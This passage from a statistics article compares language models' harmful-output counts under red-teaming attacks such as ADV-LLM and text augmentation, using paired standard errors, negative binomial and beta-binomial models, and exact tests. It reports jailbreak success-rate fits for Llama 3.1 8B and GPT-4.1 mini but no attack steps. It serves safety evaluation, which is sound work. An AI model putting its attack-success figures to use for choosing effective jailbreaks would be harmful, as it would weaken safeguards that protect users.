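(1 − ρ) + nρ(1 − f).

This factor is close to the original 1 + (n − 1)ρ when f is close to 0, and equals the fixed-list value of 1 − ρ when f is 1. With ρ = 0.062 and n = 100, covering half the population would reduce the factor from 7.1 to 4.0. A set of a few hundred prompts is unlikely to cover half of all the harmful requests people might send. Covering categories of harm is easier, because a test set may deliberately include every category of interest. Differences between categories are then part of the design, and only differences between prompts within a category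 need to count as chance.

### The same prompts for both models

Almost every model comparison uses the same prompts for each model. A hard prompt is then at least somewhat hard for both models, so part of the luck in choosing prompts cancels when one count is subtracted from the other.

Write Y_A and Y_B for the two models' counts on the same prompt. The variance of their difference is

Var(Y_B − Y_A) = Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B) − 2Cov(Y_A, Y_B).

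Once the prompt is fixed, the completions from the two models are independent, so any covariance comes from the per-prompt rates and equals n²Cov(θ_A, θ_B). Let r be the correlation between the two models' rates across prompts, and suppose that both models have the same m and ρ. Then the covariance is n² rρm(1 − m), and

Var(Y_B − Y_A) = 2n m(1 − m) × [(1 − ρ) + nρ(1 − r)].

The bracket has the same form as before, with r in place of f. Sharing prompts is as good as testing the whole population if the prompts affect both models identically (r = 1), and doesn't help if the models' weaknesses are unrelated (r = 0).

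The binomial test can remain overconfident when the two models' rates are partly correlated across prompts. With ρ = 0.062 and n = 100, a correlation of r = 0.5 still leaves a factor of 4.0 and a false-positive rate of 33 per cent. At r = 0.9 the false-positive rate is 12 per cent. Setting the bracket equal to 1 shows that the test is calibrated when r = 1 − 1/n, whatever the value of ρ, so with 100 completions per prompt the correlation would have to be 0.99.

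With one completion per prompt, the bracket is 1 − ρr, which is below 1 for any positive correlation. So on shared prompts, the same binomial test can be too cautious at n = 1 and badly overconfident at n = 100.

Wang's measurements suggest how large this swing could be. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, splitting the variance of each difference into "prediction noise", from the randomness of the answers, and "data noise", from the choice of questions. Prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. These figures are for a single answer per question. The choice of questions matters more when answers are averaged, because averaging 100 answers per question divides the prediction variance by 100 but leaves the data variance unchanged.

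Under Wang's model of question difficulty, a language model with mean accuracy p has per-question rates that follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. The parameters sum to 1, so ρ is always 0.5. If the data standard error is half the prediction standard error, r is 0.75. The factor is then 0.63 with one answer per question, which gives a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent. With 100 answers per question, the factor is 13 and the false-positive rate is about 59 per cent.

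All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent correlations for harmful outputs. They could well be lower, because models from different companies learn to refuse from different training data, whereas what makes a mathematics problem hard is more or less the same for every model.

### When one model is worse by the same factor on every prompt

The Poisson test on the totals is still correct in one important case, when harmful completions are rare enough for the Poisson distribution to apply and B's rate is λ times A's rate on every prompt. A's count on a given prompt then has some mean μ, which can vary by any amount between prompts, and B's count has mean λμ.

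Now look only at how the combined count on that prompt, T = Y_A + Y_B, divides between the models. The probability that y of t harmful completions came from B is the probability of y from B and t − y from A, divided by the probability of t in total:

[e^(−λμ)(λμ)ʸ / y!] × [e^(−μ)μᵗ⁻ʸ / (t − y)!] ÷ [e^(−(1+λ)μ)((1 + λ)μ)ᵗ / t!].

The exponentials cancel, and so do the powers of μ. What remains is

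P(Y_B = y | T = t) = [t! / (y!(t − y)!)] πʸ(1 − π)ᵗ⁻ʸ, with π = λ/(1 + λ).

This is a binomial distribution in which each harmful completion comes from B with probability π, and it no longer depends on μ. A prompt with a high rate contributes more harmful completions, but π is the same for every prompt, so the analyst can add up the counts and test the totals. If the models are equally safe, λ is 1 and π is one half.

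Models A and B produced 1,832 harmful outputs in total, 980 of them from B. If each were equally likely to come from either model, B's count would average 916 with a standard deviation of 21.4, so z is 2.99 and the p-value is 0.003. The original Poisson test gave the same z and p-value, so its standard error of 0.047 was correct if B is worse than A by the same factor on every prompt.

When harm is common, the Poisson approximation overstates the variance because each model can produce at most n harmful completions to a prompt, which limits how unevenly the harmful completions can split between the two models. If the models have identical rates on every prompt, the conditional test's variance is too large by a factor of 1/[(1 − m)(1 − ρ)]. This factor is 1.13 for text augmentation on Llama and 3.6 for ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini. The error makes the test conservative. Tests that treat each prompt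 as its own two-by-two table, such as the Mantel–Haenszel test, avoid it.

The assumption of a constant ratio is much more fragile. If B is twice as likely as A to produce harm on half of the prompts, and half as likely on the other half, neither model is worse overall. But the red team's sample will contain somewhat more of one kind of prompt than the other, and this imbalance will show up in the conditional test as a difference between the models. If the models' average rate per prompt follows the Llama fit, with 100 completions from each model, the true variance is 3.5 times the assumed variance and the false-positive rate is about 30 per cent. The spread in rates between prompts contributes to this problem because prompts with many harmful completions have the most influence on the result, but it would cause no problem if the ratio were constant.

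Feng and colleagues' fits show that the ratio between two real models' rates can vary a great deal from prompt to prompt. Under ADV-LLM, the mean rate on GPT-4.1 mini was 0.39 times the mean rate on Llama 3.1 8B, but the fitted distribution for GPT-4.1 mini puts about 11 per cent of prompts above 0.9. If the ratio were 0.39 for every prompt, none could have a rate above 0.39 on GPT-4.1 mini, because no rate on Llama can exceed 1.

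The evidence is less clear for text augmentation. If the ratio between the two models' rates were the same on every prompt, the standard deviation of the rates would be the same multiple of the mean for both models. The fitted standard deviation is 1.05 times the mean for Llama and 1.28 times for GPT-4.1 mini, but with 159 prompts, a gap of that size could be estimation error. Even equal multiples wouldn't prove a constant ratio, because two models' rates can vary by the same relative amount but be high on quite different prompts.

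A small p-value from the conditional test is therefore good evidence that the two models have different rates on at least one prompt, but this is probably true of any two models with different training. A buyer or regulator wants to know which model has the higher average rate over the prompts that matter. To answer that question, the standard error has to include the variation between prompts in the ratio of the two models' rates.

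### Paired standard errors and small prompt sets

The direct way to include it is a paired analysis, which Miller recommends whenever two models answer the same questions. For each prompt, subtract one model's average from the other's to get dᵢ = (Y_Bi − Y_Ai)/n, and compute

SE(d̄) = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (M(M − 1)) ].

The differences dᵢ vary because the completions are random and because the prompts that are hard for one model may not be hard for the other. Anything that affects both models equally drops out. The analyst doesn't have to know r or ρ, or assume a constant ratio. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra data. (Miller's worked example, with a correlation of 0.5 and no randomness in the scores, gives the reduction in variance as one third, but the formula gives a half.) An unpaired negative binomial test loses this precision and, with it, some power.

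Even in a paired design, tests can reject too often if the clusters are too small. de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2024), in *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, studied experiments that randomise within pairs, for example by treating one of two matched villages. If the regression has a separate baseline for each pair but clusters by village, a nominal 5 per cent test can reject up to 16.5 per cent of the time when the treatment does nothing. This happens because the two villages' deviations from their pair's baseline are equal and opposite, so counting them separately doubles the apparent evidence. The equivalent mistake in red teaming is to give each prompt its own baseline but cluster by each combination of prompt and model, which can be avoided by clustering by prompt alone.

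All these standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, which makes averages roughly normal when there are enough prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how many are enough by simulating benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies and counting how often each method's interval contained the truth. In the simplest case, with one model and independent questions, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained it only 92.5 per cent of the time at 100 questions. Intervals from clustered and paired standard errors also contained the truth too rarely on small sets. Bayesian intervals did much better, including one from a beta-binomial model of the clusters, the same model of varying rates that Feng and colleagues fitted.

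A shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is small next to a false-positive rate of 45 per cent, so these results don't favour going back to pooled tests. They also may not carry over directly to harmful-output counts. Half of the simulated clustered benchmarks had a ρ above 0.59, near the top of the range in the harmful-prompt fits, and the paired simulations used one yes-or-no answer per question, which is a coarser measurement than a count out of 100. On the other hand, harmful-output rates are often very skewed. If 3 per cent of prompts nearly always succeed, a set of 30 prompts has a 40 per cent chance of containing none of them, and the spread among its prompts will then look misleadingly small.

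Another problem is that the standard error is zero when a model produces no harmful completions, because every pᵢ is zero. This wrongly implies that the estimate is certain. Bowyer and colleagues point out the same failure for benchmarks where a model gets every question right or every question wrong.

Newer work tends to model the two sources of variation explicitly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a single regression that treats models as fixed and questions as random draws. Miller's paired and clustered formulas are special cases of this regression, and one overall test can cover many models before any pairwise comparisons. NIST applied a related method, the generalised linear mixed model, to 22 models and three benchmarks. This gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than the simple formulas did, but it required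 stronger assumptions. The 2026 paper includes its own first mixed model, which had the wrong random-effects structure, as a warning about how much ranking claims depend on that structure.

In a sweep, each comparison can use far fewer prompts than the full test set contains. MLCommons' 1,200 prompts are divided into 12 hazard categories, which gives about 100 per category, the largest size that Bowyer and colleagues simulated. If a paired test on 100 prompts had a false-positive rate of 7.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent, a sweep with 4.95 million comparisons and no real differences would produce about 124,000 extra false positives.

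## The negative binomial model of harmful-output counts

Miller's standard errors estimate the variation between prompts directly from the data, without assuming the shape of its distribution, whereas a negative binomial test assumes a specific shape. This assumption lets the analyst calculate a probability for every possible harmful-output count, with a single number, the dispersion φ, representing all the differences between prompts. The assumed shape fits some red-teaming data but is badly wrong for other data, and the analyst can't tell which by checking the variance alone.

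### Poisson counts with gamma rates

The model starts from a single prompt. If its per-prompt rate is θ, its expected count over n completions is Λ = nθ, and the model treats the actual count as Poisson with that mean. It then lets Λ vary from prompt to prompt according to a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and has either one hump or a peak at zero, followed by a long right tail. A gamma distribution with mean μ and variance φμ² has density

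g(λ) = λ^(1/φ − 1) e^(−λ/(φμ)) / [Γ(1/φ) (φμ)^(1/φ)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole.

To find the probability of y harmful completions to a randomly chosen prompt, average the Poisson probability over all possible values of λ:

P(Y = y) = ∫ [e^(−λ) λʸ / y!] g(λ) dλ.

Multiplying out leaves λ^(y + 1/φ − 1) times an exponential in λ, which is again the form of a gamma density, so the integral has an exact answer. The result is the negative binomial distribution:

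P(Y = y) = Γ(y + 1/φ) / [y! Γ(1/φ)] × [1/(1 + φμ)]^(1/φ) × [φμ/(1 + φμ)]ʸ.

Its mean is μ. By the law of total variance, its variance is the average Poisson variance, μ, plus the variance of Λ:

Var(Y) = μ + φμ².

As φ shrinks to zero, the prompts' expected counts become identical and the distribution becomes the Poisson. The probability that a prompt produces no harmful outputs is e^(−μ) under the Poisson and (1 + φμ)^(−1/φ) under the negative binomial, and the two can differ greatly. For text augmentation on Llama 3.1 8B, where μ = 5.36 and φ = 1.10, the expected number of prompts with a count of zero, out of 159, is less than one under the Poisson and 27 under the negative binomial.

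The University of Virginia Library's *Getting Started with Negative Binomial Regression Modeling* illustrates this with a survey that asked people how many homicide victims they knew. In one group of 159 respondents, 119 knew none. The Poisson model predicted 94, while the fitted negative binomial, with φ of about 4.9, implies about 123.

A good fit doesn't prove that the rates follow a gamma distribution, or even that prompts differ. Counts can also be overdispersed because one event makes another more likely, as Zhou and Carin (2012) point out in *Negative Binomial Process Count and Mixture Modeling*. They show that the negative binomial also arises when events come in clusters, with a Poisson number of clusters and a number of events in each that follows the logarithmic distribution. Red teaming could produce such clusters if attack software writes several disguised versions of a request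 and repeatedly samples the model's response to each, because the harmful completions would come in bunches from the versions that work.

### What φ measures

The variance of Λ is φμ², so φ is the square of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. When φ is 1, the standard deviation of the rates equals their mean, and when φ is 0.25, it is half their mean.

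Both Λ and its mean are proportional to n, so n cancels:

φ = Var(θ)/m² = ρ(1 − m)/m.

So φ stays the same however many completions the red team takes, unlike the inflation factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ. When the number of completions differs between prompts, each prompt can therefore have its own mean, nᵢm, while all of them share one φ. *Evidence synthesis for count distributions based on heterogeneous and incomplete aggregated data* (Röver, Andreas and Friede, 2014) uses the same property to combine clinical trials of different lengths.

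The formula also shows that φ and ρ can rank the same data differently. Across the 12 beta distributions that Feng and colleagues fitted, φ runs from 0.15 to 2.02. ADV-LLM on Llama has the lowest φ, even though its ρ of 0.322 is well above that of text augmentation on the same model. Its φ is low because its mean rate is 0.68, so no prompt's rate can be more than about 1.5 times the mean. φ is also more sensitive than ρ to the choice of judge. For text augmentation on Llama, replacing the HarmBench classifier with the language-model judge barely changed ρ (0.062 to 0.056) but raised φ from 1.10 to 1.69 because the mean rate fell.

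Another common form of the negative binomial makes the variance proportional to the mean. For one set of counts it is the same distribution, since μ + φμ² is μ multiplied by 1 + φμ. When the mean changes, however, the first form holds φ constant, while the proportional form holds the ratio of variance to mean constant. For text augmentation on Llama, the variance at n = 100 is 6.9 times the mean. Doubling n doubles the mean to 10.7. Holding φ constant predicts a variance of 137, and holding the ratio constant predicts 74. The exact variance formula from the previous section gives 135, so a constant φ is clearly right here. It is also right when one model is worse than another by the same factor on every prompt. The proportional form suits totals over different numbers of prompts, because each independent prompt adds the same amount to the mean and the same amount to the variance.

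Analysts need to check which convention a paper or program uses. The University of Virginia Library writes the variance as μ + μ²/k and calls k the dispersion parameter, so its k is 1/φ and a larger value means less overdispersion. Zhou and Carin do the same. Röver and colleagues found one lung-disease trial that reported "an over-dispersion estimate of 1.5" and another that reported a correction of 2. They warn that it may be unclear which convention such figures use. For counts with a mean of 5.36, a "dispersion of 2" could mean a variance of 63 (φ = 2), 20 (1/φ = 2) or 11 (twice the mean).

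### The ceiling of n completions

The Poisson distribution has no upper limit, but a red team that samples 100 completions can find at most 100 harmful ones. For a prompt with θ = 0.99, the true count has a standard deviation of about 1. Under the Poisson, the standard deviation is about 10, and the odds of a count above 100 are nearly even.

The beta-binomial distribution respects the ceiling. It keeps the binomial distribution for each prompt and lets θ follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Averaging over θ gives

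P(Y = y) = [n! / (y! (n − y)!)] × B(y + a, n − y + b) / B(a, b).

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fitted this formula directly to counts of successes on harmful requests, mathematics problems and coding tasks to predict how many items a model would succeed on after many more attempts. Their predictions, which also relied on sampling the hardest items more often, were more accurate than those of earlier methods. One of those methods sorted the observed success rates into bins of unequal width before fitting a beta distribution, which made the fitted rates too low.

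Substituting the beta distribution's mean and ρ into φ = ρ(1 − m)/m links the two models:

φ = b / [a(a + b + 1)].

When b is much larger than a + 1, this approaches 1/a. A large b confines θ to small values, where (1 − θ)^(b − 1) is close to e^(−bθ). The beta density is then close to a gamma density with shape a, for which φ = 1/a.

Text augmentation on Llama (a = 0.81, b = 14.31) is fairly close to that limit. The formula gives φ = 14.31/(0.81 × 16.12) = 1.10. With 100 completions per prompt, the variance is 36.8 under the negative binomial and 36.2 under the beta-binomial. The predicted share of prompts with no harmful completions is 17 per cent under the negative binomial and 18 per cent under the beta-binomial. The negative binomial assigns a probability of about one in ten million to counts above 100, which are impossible.

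For ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini (a = 0.16, b = 0.44), φ = 0.44/(0.16 × 1.60) = 1.72. The variances again agree to within 2 per cent, at 1,249 for the negative binomial and 1,230 for the beta-binomial. But the beta-binomial puts 35 per cent of prompts at zero and 11 per cent at 90 or more, including 3.4 per cent at exactly 100. The negative binomial puts 11 per cent at zero and 1.5 per cent between 90 and 100. With μ = 26.7, it also puts 4.7 per cent above 100, the number of completions sampled per prompt, which amounts to about seven prompts in a set of 159.

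No value of φ can correct this, because a gamma distribution can't have a second peak near the ceiling. The variances still nearly agree because φ sets the variance of the rates, which accounts for most of the variance of the counts. They differ only because the model uses a Poisson variance of nθ for each prompt instead of the binomial variance, nθ(1 − θ). Averaged over prompts, the excess is nE(θ²), which is never more than n, while the part due to differences between prompts grows with n². At n = 100, the two variances will nearly agree for almost any overdispersed data, so their agreement is weak evidence of a good fit. They can differ much more with one completion per prompt, where the negative binomial variance is 12 per cent too large for text augmentation on Llama and almost twice the true value for ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini.

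The table extends the comparison to all five fits shown earlier, with 100 completions per prompt.

| Attack and model | Mean count | φ | Zero counts, beta-binomial | Zero counts, negative binomial | Negative binomial above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text augmentation, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 1.10 | 18% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| Text augmentation, GPT-4.1 mini | 14.7 | 1.65 | 23% | 14% | 0.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1 mini | 20.1 | 0.67 | 3.9% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
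| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1 mini | 26.7 | 1.72 | 35% | 11% | 4.7% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 0.15 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 12% |

The impossible share is largest for ADV-LLM on Llama, even though its φ is the smallest, because its mean is two thirds of the ceiling. For text augmentation on GPT-4.1 mini, the negative binomial model puts hardly any probability above 100 but predicts far too few zeros. Matching the variance requires φ = 1.65, whereas the concentration of rates near zero resembles a gamma distribution with φ = 1/0.37, or 2.7. A single φ can't match both, so the best value depends partly on how the analyst estimates it.

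The total variation distance measures the overall mismatch between two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The distance between the negative binomial and the beta-binomial is about 0.02 for text augmentation on Llama and 0.38 for ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini.

Mathematical bounds explain part of this. Daly (2025), in *Approximations for the number of maxima and near-maxima in independent data*, uses a standard result that replacing a binomial distribution with a Poisson of the same mean introduces an error of at most θ in total variation. Averaged over prompts, this error is at most the mean rate, which is 0.05 for text augmentation on Llama and 0.27 for ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini. Replacing the beta distribution with a gamma adds a further error. Daly also proves a bound on the combined error, but it is too loose to help here. For text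 augmentation on Llama, the bound is about 9.5 when 1/φ is rounded to 1 (the theorem requires a whole number), while total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

### Prompts that never succeed

Some prompts may have a rate of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues suggest that hard refusals, safety filters or constrained decoding (restrictions on which tokens a model may produce) could make a request unbreakable for a given attack. Gamma and beta distributions don't allow for this, because both assign zero probability to θ = 0. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly assume that every rate lies strictly between 0 and 1.

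A zero-inflated model adds a group of prompts that never succeed. If π is their share of all prompts, the probability of a zero count becomes

P(Y = 0) = π + (1 − π)P₀,

where P₀ is the probability of a zero under the ordinary model, and every other probability shrinks by a factor of 1 − π. Feng and colleagues describe this extension for the beta distribution, and it works in the same way for the gamma.

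The mean and variance can't be used to tell whether some prompts can never succeed. If a fraction π of prompts can never succeed and the rest have dispersion φ₁, the dispersion φ over all prompts satisfies 1 + φ = (1 + φ₁)/(1 − π). With φ₁ = 1 and π = 1/3, φ is 2, the same as for a population where every prompt can succeed but the rates vary more.

A beta distribution with a small a can look much the same. The fit for ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini puts about 18 per cent of prompts below a rate of one in 10,000 and 9 per cent below one in a million. As *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* notes, n samples can't resolve rates between 0 and 1/n, so 100 completions are too few to distinguish these prompts from unbreakable ones.

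More completions would eventually distinguish the two models. Under the beta fit, the share of prompts with no success falls from 35 per cent after 100 completions to 17 per cent after 10,000 and keeps falling, whereas under a zero-inflated model it levels off at π.

The low counts can sometimes settle the question sooner. In a beta-binomial model, the ratio of prompts with one harmful completion to prompts with none is na/(n − 1 + b), which is close to a when n is large. For ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini, 159 prompts should give about 56 zeros, nine ones and five twos. If instead a third of the prompts were unbreakable and all the others had rates of at least 10 per cent, there would be a similar number of zeros, but fewer than one in 500 of the other prompts would have a count of one or two. A large group of zeros followed by a gap therefore calls for a zero-inflated model, whereas a small a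 produces zeros that tail off through ones and twos.

Judge errors can hide the gap. Kher and colleagues observe that when the judge's labels are random, θ describes the whole evaluation pipeline and not the model alone. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of refusals at random, a prompt that the model always refuses has a measured rate of 0.01, and 63 per cent of such prompts will have at least one of 100 completions labelled harmful.

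The choice between a zero-inflated model and a small a has little effect on comparisons of two language models' mean counts, for the same reason that the safest prompts hardly affect ρ, but it is important for claiming that a request is safe against unlimited attempts.

### Choosing between the two models

The negative binomial is a fair approximation when harmful completions are rare on nearly every prompt and each prompt has many completions. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* reports such data for mathematics problems and jailbreaks. In most of its data, the highest success rate was well below 1, at values such as 0.01 or 0.1. The fact that a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent has almost no effect on counts like these.

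The negative binomial can fit badly even when the average rate is low. In the earlier invented example, 97 of 100 prompts had a rate of 1 per cent and three had a rate of 99 per cent, so the mean is 3.9 per cent and φ is 18. A negative binomial with that mean and φ predicts that 79 prompts will have no harmful completions in 100 tries, but the true figure is about 36. The beta-binomial with the same mean and ρ predicts 90, which is even less accurate, although it caps each count at 100. Fitting these data requires a mixture with a separate component for the prompts that nearly always produce harmful completions.

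The beta-binomial usually describes the counts better when harm is common, when some prompts succeed nearly every time, or when there are only a few completions per prompt. Like the negative binomial, it has two parameters, but it also uses n, the number of completions per prompt, which the red team always knows. The negative binomial is the natural choice for counts with no fixed number of attempts, such as harmful outputs per user account in a month. For red-teaming counts, it is mainly convenient, because it works directly with the ratio of two means and needs only φ to describe how prompts differ.

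## Negative binomial tests for a difference between two models

A negative binomial test compares A and B as the Poisson test does, but uses μ + φμ² as the variance of a prompt's count. Suppose for now that the analyst knows φ, and that it equals 1.10 for both models. That is the value for text augmentation on Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same mean as model A.

### The regression and its standard error

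Let x be 0 for counts from model A and 1 for counts from model B. The regression treats each count as negative binomial, with a mean μ that satisfies

ln μ = β + δx.

The logarithm on the left, called a log link, makes β the log of A's mean and δ the log of the rate ratio. When every prompt gets the same number of completions, the fitted means are the sample means, so the estimate of δ is still ln(980/852) = 0.140 and only its standard error changes.

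Svensson (2025), in *Negative binomial regression and inference using a pre-trained transformer*, derives the standard error from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their best-fitting values. Each count carries a weight w = μ/(1 + φμ). Let S_A and S_B be the sums of these weights over the M prompts for each model. The information matrix for β and δ has the rows (S_A + S_B, S_B) and (S_B, S_B). Inverting it gives a variance of 1/S_A + 1/S_B for δ. Because 1/w = 1/μ + φ, this becomes

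SE(δ) = √[ (1/μ_A + φ)/M + (1/μ_B + φ)/M ].

With φ = 0 this is the Poisson formula again, since Mμ is the expected total count. With φ = 1.10, the variance is (0.187 + 1.10)/159 + (0.162 + 1.10)/159 = 0.0160, and the standard error is 0.127. So z is 1.11 and the p-value is about 0.27, against 0.003 from the Poisson test. The 95 per cent interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.90 to 1.47. (The earlier standard error of 0.122 for separate prompt sets assumed that the two models had the same ρ. Giving them the same φ implies slightly more variance for B.)

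The test also has much less power than the Poisson calculation suggested. If the true ratio were 1.15, it would detect the difference about 20 per cent of the time, not 85 per cent.

Taking more completions per prompt raises μ, which shrinks the 1/μ terms but does not change φ. In the running example the 1/μ terms make up only 14 per cent of the variance, so more completions can reduce the variance by at most that much.

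| Completions per prompt | Standard error, 159 prompts | Standard error, 636 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.189 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.127 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 0.119 | 0.059 |
| No limit | 0.118 | 0.059 |

Sending 636 prompts ten times each takes 6,360 completions per model and gives a smaller standard error than sending 159 prompts a thousand times each, which takes 159,000. To detect a ratio of 1.15 with 80 per cent power, the test needs about 1,020 prompts at 100 completions each, and would still need about 880 with unlimited completions per prompt.

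### Wald, score, likelihood-ratio and exact tests

The calculation above is a Wald test. It divides the estimate of δ by a standard error worked out at the two fitted means. (Svensson gives two formulas for the two-sided p-value and calls them equivalent, but one of them, 1 − F(z) with F the normal distribution function, is one-sided. It would give 0.13 here instead of 0.27.)

A score test fits only the null model, in which A and B share one mean μ̄. It then measures how steeply the likelihood would rise if δ moved away from zero. Swanson (1997), in *Negative binomial estimation and testing*, gives a closed form for two groups of equal size, which amounts to

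z = (Ȳ_B − Ȳ_A) / √[ 2(μ̄ + φμ̄²)/M ],

where Ȳ_A and Ȳ_B are the sample means. For A and B, μ̄ is 5.76 and z is 1.10.

A likelihood-ratio test fits the negative binomial model twice, once with a single mean for both language models and once with a separate mean for each, and takes twice the difference between the log-likelihoods. Under the null hypothesis, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. Here the statistic is 1.22, equivalent to a z of 1.11.

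All three tests rely on approximations that improve as the data grow. Geneticists often have only two or three samples per group, so Robinson and Smyth developed an exact conditional test in *Small-sample estimation of negative binomial dispersion, with applications to SAGE data* (2008). It uses the fact that the sum of M negative binomial counts with mean μ and dispersion φ is also negative binomial, with mean Mμ and dispersion φ/M. Given the combined total for both models, the probability of each possible split under the null hypothesis does not depend on μ. The p-value is the total probability of all splits no more likely than the observed one.

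This is the conditional test from the Poisson case with a wider distribution. B's count out of the 1,832 harmful outputs follows a beta-binomial distribution with both parameters equal to M/φ, or 144.5. The expected count is still 916, but the standard deviation is 57.9 instead of 21.4. B's actual count of 980 gives a p-value of 0.27.

The exact test requires the same number of completions from both models, which most red teams have. When the numbers differ, Robinson and Smyth replace each count with the value at the same percentile of a distribution with a common sample size, which makes the test approximate. Even with equal numbers, the test is exact only if the counts follow a negative binomial distribution with the stated φ.

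### Few prompts and small means

With 159 prompts and more than 800 harmful outputs per model, the four tests agree to two decimal places. Simulations show where they diverge.

Robinson and Smyth generated 1,000 pairs of groups with no real difference, repeated this 30 times, and gave every test the true φ. Typical counts were between 2 and 8, φ was 1, and each group had either two or five observations. The Wald and likelihood-ratio tests rejected more than 5 per cent of the time. The score test came closest to 5 per cent with two observations per group but did worse with five. Since the tests used the true φ, these errors come entirely from the approximations. Only the exact test never exceeded its stated level. It was somewhat conservative because counts are whole numbers, so the possible p-values rarely include exactly 5 per cent.

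The approximations are far more accurate with as few as 15 observations per group. Swanson simulated 10,000 null data sets for each combination of three means (1, 2 and 5), three values of φ (0.2, 0.5 and 1) and two group sizes (15 and 25), estimating φ each time. The one-sided false-positive rates of the score and likelihood-ratio tests were all close to 5 per cent, with the likelihood-ratio test the most liberal. Swanson found no practical difference in power between them. However, Swanson replaced every data set whose overall variance was below its mean, so the rates exclude the most difficult cases for a negative binomial model.

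In *Analysis of Frequency Count Data Using the Negative Binomial Distribution*, White and Bennetts (1996) found that, for ecological counts, the likelihood-ratio test had about the same power as ordinary analysis of variance to detect a difference in means, but also provided information about dispersion. Poisson regression had a false-positive rate above 5 per cent even after a correction for overdispersion.

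So a red team with a hundred or more prompts can choose among these tests largely for convenience, as long as both models produced a reasonable number of harmful outputs. The Wald test is convenient because it needs only the two means and φ.

### When φ is an estimate

In practice the analyst has to estimate φ, usually from the same counts. An estimate that is too low by chance makes the standard error too small and z too far from zero. An estimate that is too high has the opposite effect, but the two do not cancel. Mixing z values with different spreads produces more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so a cut-off of 1.96 is too low.

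For normally distributed data, Student's t distribution solves this problem exactly. With three observations per group, the correct cut-off is 2.78, and a test that used 1.96 would have a false-positive rate of 12 per cent. With 15 per group, the cut-off is 2.05 and the rate is 6 per cent. With 159, the cut-off is 1.97 and the difference hardly matters. Counts are not normal, so the t distribution is only a rough guide. But a sweep can easily have groups small enough for the correction to matter, since splitting 159 prompts across 12 harm categories leaves about 13 in each.

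Estimates of φ can also be biased. Maximum likelihood tends to underestimate φ in small samples, because it measures the spread around means fitted to the same data. In the preprint of their paper, Robinson and Smyth (2007) ran the exact test using several estimators of φ, with two observations per group. Estimators that underestimated φ on average produced too many false positives, and those that overestimated it made the test conservative.

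*Accurate inference in negative binomial regression* (Kenne Pagui, Salvan and Sartori, 2020) gives an example with 18 counts of bacterial colonies at six doses of a chemical. Maximum likelihood estimated φ at 0.049, while a method designed to reduce the bias gave 0.069. The standard error of the main effect rose from 0.088 to 0.098, and its z fell from about 3.6 to 3.2. The effect was still significant at the 5% level, but a z of 2.1 reduced by the same proportion would no longer be.

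Two simulation studies from medicine and genetics found that ordinary negative binomial regression gave too many false positives at sample sizes common in red teaming. *eQTL mapping of rare variant associations using RNA-seq data* reports inflated false-positive rates with samples of 15 and 30. *Performance of model-based vs. permutation tests* simulated opioid deaths in a trial that randomised 67 communities. Wald tests that used the model's own standard error and a normal cut-off rejected too often. A t-test kept its false-positive rate at the nominal level when the standard error came from the observed spread of the data, with a small-sample correction. These results seem to conflict with Swanson's, but Swanson examined neither the Wald test nor data from a design as complicated as the community trial.

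An analyst with fewer than about 50 prompts should therefore use a t cut-off and not rely on the model-based standard error alone. The same applies to larger sets when a few prompts account for most of the harmful outputs, because φ then depends almost entirely on those prompts.

### The same prompts for both models

The standard error of 0.127 assumes that A and B each received their own random prompts, but they received the same 159. As before, some of the variation between prompts cancels if r, the correlation between the two models' per-prompt rates, is positive. The covariance between the two log means is rφ/M, and the correct variance is

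Var(δ) = [ 1/μ_A + 1/μ_B + 2φ(1 − r) ] / M.

The table applies this to the running example. It also gives the false-positive rate of the unpaired test, which always uses 0.127, and the power of both versions when the true rate ratio is 1.3.

| r | Correct standard error | z | p | False positives, unpaired | Power, unpaired | Power, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 1.11 | 0.27 | 5% | 55% | 55% |
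| 0.5 | 0.095 | 1.47 | 0.14 | 0.9% | 56% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 0.060 | 2.34 | 0.02 | under 0.01% | 60% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.047 | 2.99 | 0.003 | under 0.01% | 63% | over 99.9% |

When r is 1, the φ terms vanish and the Poisson standard error of 0.047 is correct, as in the earlier result for a constant ratio between the models. If the correlation is not negative, the correct p-value for A and B could therefore be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.27, and the analyst cannot determine it from the totals and φ. On shared prompts, an unpaired negative binomial test protects against false positives but misses many real differences. At r = 0.9, it would miss 40 per cent of differences of this size, while a paired test would miss about 1 per cent.

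One remedy is to put a prompt effect in the regression. A model's expected count on a prompt is then its mean multiplied by a difficulty factor shared by both models and a second factor specific to that prompt and model. The shared factor cancels in the comparison, so only variation in the second factor adds to the error. Leaving out the second factor gives the bivariate negative binomial model, in which both counts on a prompt come from the same gamma-distributed rate.

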